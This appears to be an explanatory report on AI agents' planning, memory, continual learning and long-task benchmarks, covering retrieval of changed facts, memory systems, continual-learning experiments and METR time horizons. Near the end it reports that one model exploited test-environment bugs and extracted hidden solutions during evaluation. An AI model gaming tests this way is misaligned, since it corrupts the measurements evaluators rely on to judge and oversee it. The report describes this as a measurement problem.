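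The errors weren't fully independent. One move needed 18 votes because several responses made the same mistake, reading a peg's bottom disk as its top one. The correct answer still won, but the run could have failed if responses had repeated an error more often on a few moves.

People supplied the whole solution strategy in the prompt, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. They also decided that each step should be one move. A few lines of ordinary code could follow the same rule without error, so the model's role was much like its role in Schuurmans's Turing machine. The model did no planning, but the experiment is a clear case of a scaffold compensating for unreliable execution.

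Meyerson and colleagues themselves distinguish insight into how to solve a problem from execution. In a preliminary experiment, they had the model split multiplication problems into parts and vote on each split. The method solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. This result is a small step toward removing the human planner, since long multiplication has a well-known division into parts. The researchers leave open whether important problems generally have such a division, and whether anyone can find it with reasonable resources.

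### From puzzles to open situations

A planning puzzle states the possible actions and their effects, so the prompt already contains the world model that LeCun says a planner needs. Someone planning an office move has no such complete list. The landlord may refuse a date, the new building may lack a goods elevator, and a signed lease can't be undone as easily as a move in a block puzzle. Nor can a program verify the plan beforehand, as it can for a puzzle.

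Success on puzzles therefore shows that a model can search for a solution when it knows what each action does, but not that it can discover what actions do, notice when it has misunderstood the situation, or decide which goal is worth pursuing. Shojaee and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a simulator can check every step of a puzzle but not every step of less structured work. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to an open-ended situation because it hides the rules, but its games still respond consistently and let the player try again.

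Failures on puzzles also carry over only partly to real jobs. A model that loses its place after 40 moves of a known procedure would probably struggle with a long, exact job it had to do unaided. One illegal move invalidates a Tower of Hanoi solution, but many real jobs tolerate small mistakes, such as a mislabeled box in an office move, and allow corrections along the way. The (1 − e)ⁿ formula can therefore make these jobs look harder than they are.

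## Long context, retrieval and notes as a form of memory

Unlike a puzzle's rules, the history of a job that lasts for months may not fit in a prompt. A model can work only from the text in its context window, and engineers have four main ways to get old information into it. They can leave the whole history there, search an outside store, have the model keep notes, or replace the history with a summary. The best models now find facts in very long texts, but memory systems still have trouble when a fact changes, and researchers disagree about whether any of these methods can replace learning.

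### One address, four kinds of memory

Suppose one of the bookkeeper's clients, Bell Optical, moves from 4 Mill Lane to 19 Harbour Road in March. In September, the assistant has to send it a letter.

With a long enough context window, the assistant can read the entire correspondence. It will see both addresses, and it has to find the email about the move and recognize that the new address replaces the one on the old letterhead. This method keeps everything until the window fills up, but it takes a lot of computation and money. Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so n tokens require about n²/2 comparisons, and doubling the text quadruples that number. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's window as one million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the price as $10 per million input tokens, so filling the window once costs about $10. Sending the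 same text with each of 50 tool calls would cost $500 at that price, although OpenAI has separate rates for text it has already processed and cached.

Retrieval avoids most of this cost by putting only a few passages in the window. A small network turns each stored passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the question and ranks the passages by

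similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

where q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. Nothing in the formula favors recent passages, so the old letterhead can outrank the email about the move. If the email reads only "we've moved to 19 Harbour Road" and doesn't name the company, the search may miss it altogether.

A model that keeps notes can write "Bell Optical: 19 Harbour Road since March" and read that one line in September. It loses whatever it didn't write down, such as the fact that Bell's accounts office stayed at Mill Lane. A model can also rely too much on its notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a test in which Kimi K2.5 always brought up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it.

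With compaction, the summary might record that the assistant updated Bell's details but leave out the address. The risk of losing the address grows with each round. If each compaction has a 90 percent chance of keeping it, its chance of surviving ten is only about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

These methods work better together. In Codex, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details the notes left out. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a similar combination, with complete logs in cheap storage, summaries for routine use and the most important passages stored where they can be accessed quickly. The searchable log that helped models in the ARC-AGI-3 games also kept details a summary would have dropped.

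### Finding a fact in a million tokens

Long context windows used to be less useful than their size suggested. *AI-native Memory* (2024) cites tests in which models could use much less text effectively than their developers claimed. It concludes from its own experiments that models could hardly ever find information in a long text and reason about it at the same time.

In OpenAI's eight-needle recall test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce its response to a particular one. The table gives scores in percent. The figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's launch page, and those for the two older models come from an OpenAI announcement that CodingFleet, a software vendor, reproduces.

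| Length of text in tokens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3 | 98.1 | Not given | Not given |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3 | 87.5 | Not given | Not given |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5 | 81.5 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 96.3 |

GPT-5.4 lost most of its accuracy as the text grew, while Astra lost almost none. OpenAI tested its own models and reports the best score across reasoning effort levels, so everyday recall may be worse. Still, the best models can now find things in a long context window, at least on this kind of test, contrary to the old objection that models can't.

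The test is easier than the September letter in one respect, because the question specifies which of the eight responses is needed, while nobody tells the assistant that Bell has had two addresses.

### When the old fact stays in memory

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. A similarity search for the current fact ranked an outdated statement first 53 percent of the time. Sorting the two most similar statements by date put the current one first 92.5 percent of the time, but the outdated one usually stayed in the context window too.

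Overwriting the old statement solves that problem if the system can tell that both statements describe the same fact. A method that matched exact names put the current value first for 97.2 percent of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone, it did so for only 16.9 percent. Overwriting also destroys history that the bookkeeper may need, for example to check where last year's invoices went, so some systems keep the old statement but mark it as invalid.

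An outdated statement can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the search also finds the current one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. When the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. The "current" facts were invented and often contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as a statement that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may have given the outdated answer because it was familiar, so the effect could be smaller for facts they had not seen in training, such as a person's address.

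Memory can make an agent perform worse. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated agents that choose a tool for each task. Partway through, the right tools changed without warning. During this reversal, an agent with append-only memory, which kept every record of which tools had worked, succeeded on 21% of tasks, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory. An agent that revoked memories once new evidence contradicted them succeeded on 95%.

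According to Zhou and colleagues, memory does more harm than good when ξη > b, where ξ is the probability that an outdated memory turns up, η is the probability that the agent follows it, and b is how much memories that are still valid raise the success rate. If outdated memories turn up half the time and the agent follows 40 percent of them, valid memories have to raise the success rate by at least 20 percentage points to make up for the damage.

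A fixed program made the choices in that simulation, so the results show what happens when an agent relies on its memory, not how often a language model would do so. Zhou and colleagues also tested a real model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on questions about changed facts. The model answered 58.3 percent correctly when its memory kept every version of a fact and 89.0 percent when it kept only the latest. They don't report a score without memory for that test, so it confirms that old entries reduce accuracy but not that they can make memory worse than none.

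A change to one fact can also make others out of date. If Bell's delivery charge depends on its address, the old charge is wrong too, though nobody has corrected it. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, built conversations that test for this kind of error. Even with the full history in the context window, the best model they tested gave the current value only 27.7 percent of the time. The shorter conversations had about 3,000 tokens, so length wasn't the main problem. But the models were small or inexpensive and had their reasoning modes off, so the results may not apply to a model like Astra.

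Fan and colleagues then told models to write out how each relevant value had changed before answering. On samples of 60 questions, this raised accuracy by 32 to 67 points across six memory and retrieval systems. About 15 to 32 of those points came from the structured instructions, and the rest from the added context and a general request to extract relevant information. The weights stayed the same, so much of the failure seems to be that the models could trace the changes but didn't do so unprompted. But the instructions targeted the same kinds of error as the traps, so the gain would probably be smaller elsewhere.

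### Facts and skills

A bookkeeper who has handled hundreds of address changes may have learned not just the addresses but also how to notice when a request looks like fraud, and she can use that skill on a client she has never met. Searching her emails can't return that skill, because no single email contains it.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that someone who writes a paper with a model has to put that paper back in its context window before they can work on a follow-up. Even then, the model sees only the finished text, not the failed drafts that taught its human coauthor what to avoid. NVIDIA notes that people improve with experience even though they forget most of the details. For example, a student who can't recall the first word of a lecture still benefits from it.

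A context window can hold some skills as well as facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro's translations into Kalamang relied on a grammar in its window, and good examples in a prompt can change how a model approaches a class of problems. But a perfect score on the eight-needle test doesn't show that a model has improved at anything. Benchmarks that give an agent a series of related tasks test more directly whether it improves.

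### Context or weights

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei returned to the question in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. According to an unofficial summary by Stellar Moments, he thinks the general abilities from pretraining and reinforcement learning, together with a million tokens of context, may already be enough. He also described longer contexts as an engineering problem rather than a research one.

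Patel makes the argument concrete in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become worth the cost, so perhaps a model only needs those six months in its context window. If the job produces 30,000 tokens of text each working day, six months come to about 3.75 million tokens, or roughly four of Astra's windows. That is close to feasible for office work done in text, but much less realistic for the video editors Patel asked Amodei about, since video takes up far more of the window.

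Patel himself thinks that what a model learns has to get back into its weights. He considers a store of context unsustainable because it keeps growing as the model learns from more users. People compress their experience instead, and he thinks the compression helps them generalize. He compares a model's context to the memory of savants who can recall random tables of numbers years later. Around 30 to 50 percent of a lab's computation goes to running models for users. The models encounter real organizations and their own mistakes in this work, and he considers it a waste that almost none of it improves them.

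Patel's point about compute is strong. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) explains that a model uses compute every time it reads memory stored as text, while storing memory in the weights takes more compute up front. It therefore makes sense to store a lesson in the weights if millions of sessions need it, but not to store Bell's address there.

His argument from compression is less decisive because notes compress too. A model could reduce 100 fraud cases to five warning signs that every copy of it can read. The dispute then depends on how much expertise can be put into words. The investment firm a16z's *Why We Need Continual Learning* argues that context isn't enough for tacit knowledge, contests with an adversary, or real discoveries such as new mathematics. The mathematics example already looks doubtful. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most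 186 apart, improving on a bound of 240, and doesn't mention any change to its weights during the work. Tacit knowledge is a better example, because a person who can't explain a skill can't write it down for a model either.

### The charge of contortion

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Bengio, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) objects to these substitutes for memory even when they work. The paper defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides human cognition into ten abilities worth 10 percent each. GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 scored 57, but both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

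They use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that cover up such weaknesses. Long context windows make up for missing long-term storage, but using them takes a lot of compute and strains the model's attention. They also don't expect this method to scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Retrieval hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what is in its weights and has no lasting memory of its own experience. People who mistake these workarounds for general ability may misjudge how close AGI is.

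In one of their sample tests, the AI has to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. An assistant with a notes file could pass, and the answer alone wouldn't show where it got the address. Defenders of notes can reasonably ask why the source matters if the answer is right. The best response is that some of the other tests, such as applying a user's corrections consistently and without a reminder, are harder to pass by looking things up. A system that searches its notes only when asked would fail them.

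Hendrycks and colleagues also don't rule out added components, and suggest that long-term memory could be a module, such as a LoRA adapter, that continually adjusts the weights. They object to using stored text as a substitute for learning. Their claim about days and weeks is a prediction, and better context and notes could still prove it wrong.

### Changing the weights without losing old skills

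Catastrophic forgetting is the main obstacle to learning in the weights, and a model with just two weights can show why. Let its prediction be

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and suppose it has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), using the weights (1, 0). Now it has to output 0 for the input (1, 1), but its prediction is 1. Both inputs are 1, so gradient descent lowers both weights equally until they reach (0.5, −0.5). The new answer is right, but the old one has changed from 1 to 0.5. The weights (1, −1) would have given both right answers. Training on the new example alone missed them because nothing in that example protected the old answer.

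This is why mixing old examples with new ones helps. The brain seems to have another solution. According to Transformer, the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns that hardly overlap, while the neocortex changes more gradually. Some evidence suggests that forgetting may be worse in larger language models, so developers can't count on getting rid of it by making models bigger.

Several research projects similarly use separate parts of a system to learn new material and preserve older knowledge. Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a frozen main model. The small network updates its weights when it encounters surprising input. Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, updates different parts of a model at different rates, so that some can absorb recent material while others preserve older knowledge.

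In test-time training, a model keeps training on the text it is reading. It predicts the next token and adjusts some of its weights as it goes, which compresses the text into those weights. NVIDIA reports that one version, TTT-E2E, scaled well with context length in both speed and prediction accuracy. The models had only 3 billion parameters, and the experiments used long texts rather than months of learning on a job. Good average predictions also don't guarantee that a model can later repeat an exact detail, such as an address.

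*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that such research may bring learning in the weights sooner than most people assume. But the memory that OpenAI released with Astra in September 2026 was still text. Its launch page describes notes and searchable windows but mentions no weight updates from use. Astra's built-in knowledge ended in April, so anything later had to come from its context or a search. OpenAI has since replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra.

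Businesses can already change a model's weights between uses. Google's Vertex AI lets customers train LoRA adapters for Gemini, but someone has to collect the examples and start the training. The founders of the start-up Engram want this training to be continuous. They argue in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that models are now limited less by raw intelligence than by their understanding of new and changing contexts, and their company advertises models that are "always training".

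A fact like Bell's address is harder to check and correct in a model's weights than in a notes file. A bookkeeper can open the file, see that it still lists Mill Lane, and delete the line, but she can't do that with an adapter. Even a model that learned her clients' habits in its weights would probably do better to look up their addresses.

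## Experiments on learning across a sequence of tasks

An AI assistant that can look up a company's new address may still be no better at bookkeeping after six months of work. To test whether agents improve with experience, researchers give them a series of related tasks and compare their scores with and without memory of earlier tasks. In several such experiments from 2026, agents usually benefited from their history, but often they worked faster without producing better results.

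### Separating learning from ability

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems learn across a sequence of tasks. The tasks in each sequence share a hidden structure, so what a system learns from one can help with the next. A model can't know this structure from its training but can discover it as it works. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues tested each system with its history and again with a fresh start on every task. High or rising scores alone wouldn't prove that a system is learning, because a strong model may already know how to do the work and later tasks may be easier.

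The difference between the two scores is the gain. Since the tasks use different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its normalized gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25 percent. An agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a normalized gain of 25 percent. A second measure, normalized reward, compares every system with GPT-5.4 working without history. A system that does very badly without history can therefore have a high gain and a low reward.

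The benchmark has 301 tasks in six domains:

| Domain | Tasks | What carries over | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | An accurate map of the occupied channels |
| Software repair | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the code is and how to test it | A working fix in few steps |
| Disease forecasting | 20 datasets from five studies | Which traits predict survival | Better forecasts than the study's overall average |
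| Database questions | 40 questions | What the tables and columns mean | A right answer after few queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three opponents | Chips won |
| Furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and price effects | Small forecasting errors |

The radio task shows why hidden structure is useful. A single scan doesn't reveal silent transmitters, so without history every system scored about 19.8 out of 90, whichever model it used. With its history, GPT-5.4 scored 46.2.

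In the database task, the agent answers questions about Amazon products and reviews. The researchers disguised the column names and stored electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A right answer after three queries scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and a wrong answer scores zero. After question 20, the layout changes. For example, a column with updated electronics prices appears, but the old one stays. An agent that keeps using the old column gets an outdated price and no error message.

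### Plain history against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of five models and different kinds of memory. The simplest kind kept the whole conversation in the context window. In the notepad version, the model kept its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a "playbook" after each task. They also tested Claude Code and Codex, which compact long conversations. Each system ran five times, except Codex, which mostly ran once. The table gives normalized gain and reward in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals, and the cost of a full run.

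| Memory | Model | Gain | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | $18.30 |
| Plain history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Plain history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | $31.50 |
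| Plain history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 ± 4.7 | $7.60 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.20 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 ± 3.4 | $13.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | $14.30 |
| Plain history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 ± 4.1 | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats systems built to manage memory, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched plain history's gain at the same cost. Plain history gained more than twice as much as ACE or the notepad in that test. The confidence ranges are also too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in each system's score without history, which comes from a single run. Short sequences probably favor plain history too, since most or all of the conversation may fit in the context window.

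The notepad's low reward with Sonnet comes mostly from disease forecasting, where Sonnet with the notepad did worse than a forecast that gave every group of patients the study's average survival rate. Without that domain, the notepad's reward would be about 20 percent, compared with 29 percent for plain history. In poker, the notes do seem to have hurt Sonnet's play. It won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) with no memory of earlier hands, but only 115 when it kept notes.

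The official leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, gives somewhat different figures. Plain history and Claude Code both show a gain of 24.1 percent with Sonnet, and the notepad version's reward is 13.2 percent. In November 2026 the leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems, with no scores for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the largest gains came when earlier tasks supplied information that was missing from the current one. In the sales task, the agent sees one store's data for the past year, and the company deletes older records. An agent that saves them can fit its forecasts to more years and more stores. With plain history, Sonnet captured about 71 percent of the possible improvement on this task. Poker depends more on inferring a pattern from behavior, and the gains were small. The agents were evidently better at keeping records than at working out how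 an opponent plays. A player who knew the opponents' rules would win about 1,139 big blinds. The best system won 343, only 59 more than it won without history.

### How the agents went wrong

One agent in the sales task overreacted to its latest result. After scoring 0.945, it decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. Its next score was almost the same, 0.936, but this time it decided it had underestimated sales of the same product. It predicted 321 sales the following year, rising to 580 four years later.

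In the disease task, an agent failed to use data from earlier studies. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the fifteenth dataset lacked the traits that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had measured some of those traits, but the agent decided that the 28 groups belonged to another study and gave them all the same survival rates.

Asawa and colleagues also report that agents often held on to early mistakes about the database, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Telling an agent to trust recent evidence more might help with the database but make the sales forecasts even less stable, so the agent has to judge which lessons still apply. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a related problem in those games, where outdated notes from one level hurt play on the next.

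To measure whether older lessons still help after conditions change, Asawa and colleagues looked at the first task after each change, before the agent had any feedback on the new conditions. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with plain history, showed almost no benefit from earlier experience on these tasks. But this measure gives the first tasks little weight because there are so few of them. Only five of the 120 poker hands open a new stage, so even an excellent learner would score low on it.

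### Faster work, but rarely better results

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on machine-learning research. The agents had 30 minutes per task to build a model that, for example, forecasts traffic or finds the equation behind some data. The tasks came in nine series of three to five. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files throughout a series, while another started fresh on every task. The comparison leaves out the first task in each series, because neither copy has any experience at that point, so 32 tasks remain.

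They measured the final result and also how quickly the agent found good solutions. The speed measure averages the best score so far over the whole time limit:

search score = (1/B) × ∫ (best score by time t) dt, from 0 to B

where B is the time limit. If an agent finds a solution worth 0.8 after 6 of its 30 minutes and never improves on it, its search score is 0.8 × 24/30 = 0.64. If it finds the same solution after 15 minutes, it gets 0.40, although the final result is identical. The table shows how many points, on a 100-point scale, each agent gained by keeping its history.

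| Agent | Gain in search score | Gain in final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

With history, all five agents searched faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better results. On average, agents with history led by 24.0 points after a quarter of the time and by 1.2 at the deadline. Most of the benefit was a head start; Kimi K3, for instance, reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner. Once Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent kept an advantage.

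The smaller gains in speed are uncertain. The researchers repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its gain in search score varied by up to 7.1 points between repetitions. This variation is larger than the average gain for GPT-5.6 Sol and for GPT-5.4, though the researchers call it small.

They also tested whether the content of the memory mattered. Agents started each task fresh but received cards with lessons they had written during earlier tasks, either from the same series or from an unrelated one. The relevant cards improved the first solution for three of four agents but slowed their search. For Sonnet, they worsened the first solution but sped up the search. Relevant cards didn't consistently improve final results. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as relevant ones, so relevant knowledge can't explain the whole gain. In one case,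 very specific cards led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) found a similar effect of experience on programming agents. Giving the agents verified lessons from earlier work raised the share of tasks they solved by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero. But most of the agents used fewer tokens with the lessons.

These results fit Asawa and colleagues' better than the headline figures suggest. Two of their six domains also reward saving steps, and in the radio and sales tasks an agent can't recover the missing information just by working longer. History is most likely to improve the final result when it contains something the agent can't find again. If the agent can rediscover everything within the task, history mostly saves time, which is still valuable to a business that pays for every hour of an agent's work.

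### Examples, explanations and unrelated tasks

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the final test fixed and varies the experience before it. In its puzzle task, an agent reads an incomplete story and can ask 20 questions to uncover the rest. The paper compares the agent's score on a story when it has had no preparation with its score on the same story after it has worked through six others. After each of those six, the agent sees the solution, a reference dialogue with good questions, and its own guess and score.

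After preparation, Qwen 3.6 Plus improved from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. The other four models' scores changed by between −3.8 and +5.9 points, and the confidence range for each change included zero. Qwen still scored lower after preparation than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without it, so a high score is poor evidence of learning. The agents may also have improved by imitating the reference dialogues rather than learning from their own mistakes.

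Another part of the benchmark tests how much explanations help. The agent tries a math problem that requires a program, then sees either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code. It then gets the same problem with new inputs. Qwen solved 94 percent after the full explanation and 6 percent after seeing only the answer. The gap was at least 32 points for all seven models. An agent with the code in its context window only has to adapt a program, so the high scores show that models follow instructions well. They are much worse at working out a method from its result, which may be the only feedback an agent gets at work.

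Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, tested whether memory helps when tasks aren't designed to build on one another. They compared sequences in which later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or workflows with ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee such reuse. Differences between memory designs were clearer on the sequences built for reuse. On the ordinary sequences and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. These results support Asawa and colleagues' use of hidden structure, but they also suggest that such benchmarks overstate how much memory would help in a job whose tasks have less in common.

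In these experiments, experience sometimes helped, but keeping more of it wasn't always better. The numbers aren't comparable because Asawa and colleagues' 25.4 percent is a share of the possible improvement, while Qwen's 12.6 points and Kimi's 21.3 are differences on two unrelated scales.

### When access to history counts as learning

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a review from October, describes four conditions for a useful memory: the system must preserve a record, find it when needed, use it in its reasoning, and do better as a result. Testing whether an agent can recall an old conversation checks only the first two. To show learning, the agent has to outperform an otherwise identical agent that lacks the experience.

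Even that comparison can't show how long the improvement lasts or how general it is. The review recommends repeating the test after a delay and after the agent has worked on other material, because a gain may disappear. It also recommends changing a rule and measuring how long the agent takes to recover, and testing transfer with new tasks that share a method with the old ones but don't repeat their answers. Other controls give the agent a fixed collection of documents or extra computation instead of new experience.

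The 2026 experiments meet some of these conditions. Asawa and colleagues change the database and bring back earlier poker opponents, and Qin and colleagues vary the content of the cards. But comparing an agent's performance with and without its history usually can't show whether a gain comes from a reusable lesson or from saved code or data.

### From dozens of tasks to months on a job

A series of tasks in Qin and colleagues' experiment lasts at most two and a half hours, and Asawa and colleagues' longest series has 120 poker hands. Six months of office work, by comparison, could fill Astra's context window several times over. Such short experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent retains lessons after repeated compaction, or whether it can learn from a decision whose result takes weeks to appear.

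Simulated time can make an experiment sound longer than it is. *MetaClaw* (2026) covers 44 simulated workdays, but each of the first 30 has only 10 to 15 questions. Cheng and colleagues have agents run a vending business for a simulated year, but for each decision an agent sees only the current state of the business and summaries of at most eight recent steps. They also don't compare these agents with one that has no memory, so rising profits could come from better stock or more cash instead of learning.

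Longer sequences are starting to appear. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked tasks in each of five domains. Working through them in order generally improved performance, but the gains varied widely by model and domain. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses long sequences of office-style work in which agents must pass each level to unlock the next. It concludes that continual learning remains a key challenge for current scaffolds.

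Memory that helps an agent early on can hurt it later. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports an experiment in which a small Qwen model with the memory system Mem0 answered the same 50 questions after different numbers of training dialogues. After 64 dialogues, memory raised the model's score by 7.1 points, but it lowered the score by 10.4 points after 128 and by 13.9 after 256. When a second set of runs is included, the early gain shrinks to 3.2 points and the final loss to 11.6. A test that stopped at 64 dialogues would have missed the harm. Safeguards may help, since Wang (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, found that successive improvements to an agent added up only when the process guarded against losing earlier gains.

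None of the four main experiments tested a system that updates its weights. Asawa et al. and Cheng et al. would allow such systems, but so far they have tested only fixed models. The results therefore show the limits of learning through context and notes, but they don't show that updating the weights would work better.

There are no human scores to compare with the agents' either. Experts reviewed Asawa and colleagues' tasks and judged them learnable, but that doesn't show how much a person would improve over the same sequence. The best agent captured 25 percent of the possible improvement, which would be a serious weakness if people captured 90 percent but close to human performance if they captured 30 percent. Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some of the tasks.

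## What agents do in real work

Workplace reports can cover much longer jobs than experiments do. The goals are real, the instructions are often vague, and other people change things while the agent is working. But companies rarely repeat a job with a different scaffold, so it is hard to tell how much the model, the scaffold and the staff each contributed. And most of the reports come from companies that sell the agents.

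### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to express test results in hours of human work. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model then gets six runs at every task. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

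chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives a much shorter 80 percent horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. These imply a β of about 0.58. If the curve held for very short tasks, the model would succeed 95 percent of the time on tasks of about two minutes. METR hasn't measured horizons at such high reliability, because it would need many more short tasks. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50 percent success doesn't address reliability at all.

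Random slips can't explain the whole gap between 50 percent and 80 percent horizons. If fatal mistakes came at a constant rate, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes, not 27. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, for example, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When a model fails the same task six times out of six, it probably lacks something the task needs.

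A time horizon measures a model together with its scaffold. METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold such as ReAct or Codex, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Marcus thinks code interpreters, automatic checks and harnesses produced much of the recent progress. METR found that Claude Code did no better than ReAct, which is evidence against a large benefit from elaborate harnesses. But METR's scaffolds all give the model tools, so the comparison doesn't test how much the tools contribute.

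### The trend and its newest readings

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, roughly tripling each year. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol made measurement harder still by exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. Its time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored those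 runs, and METR endorsed none of these figures.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year.

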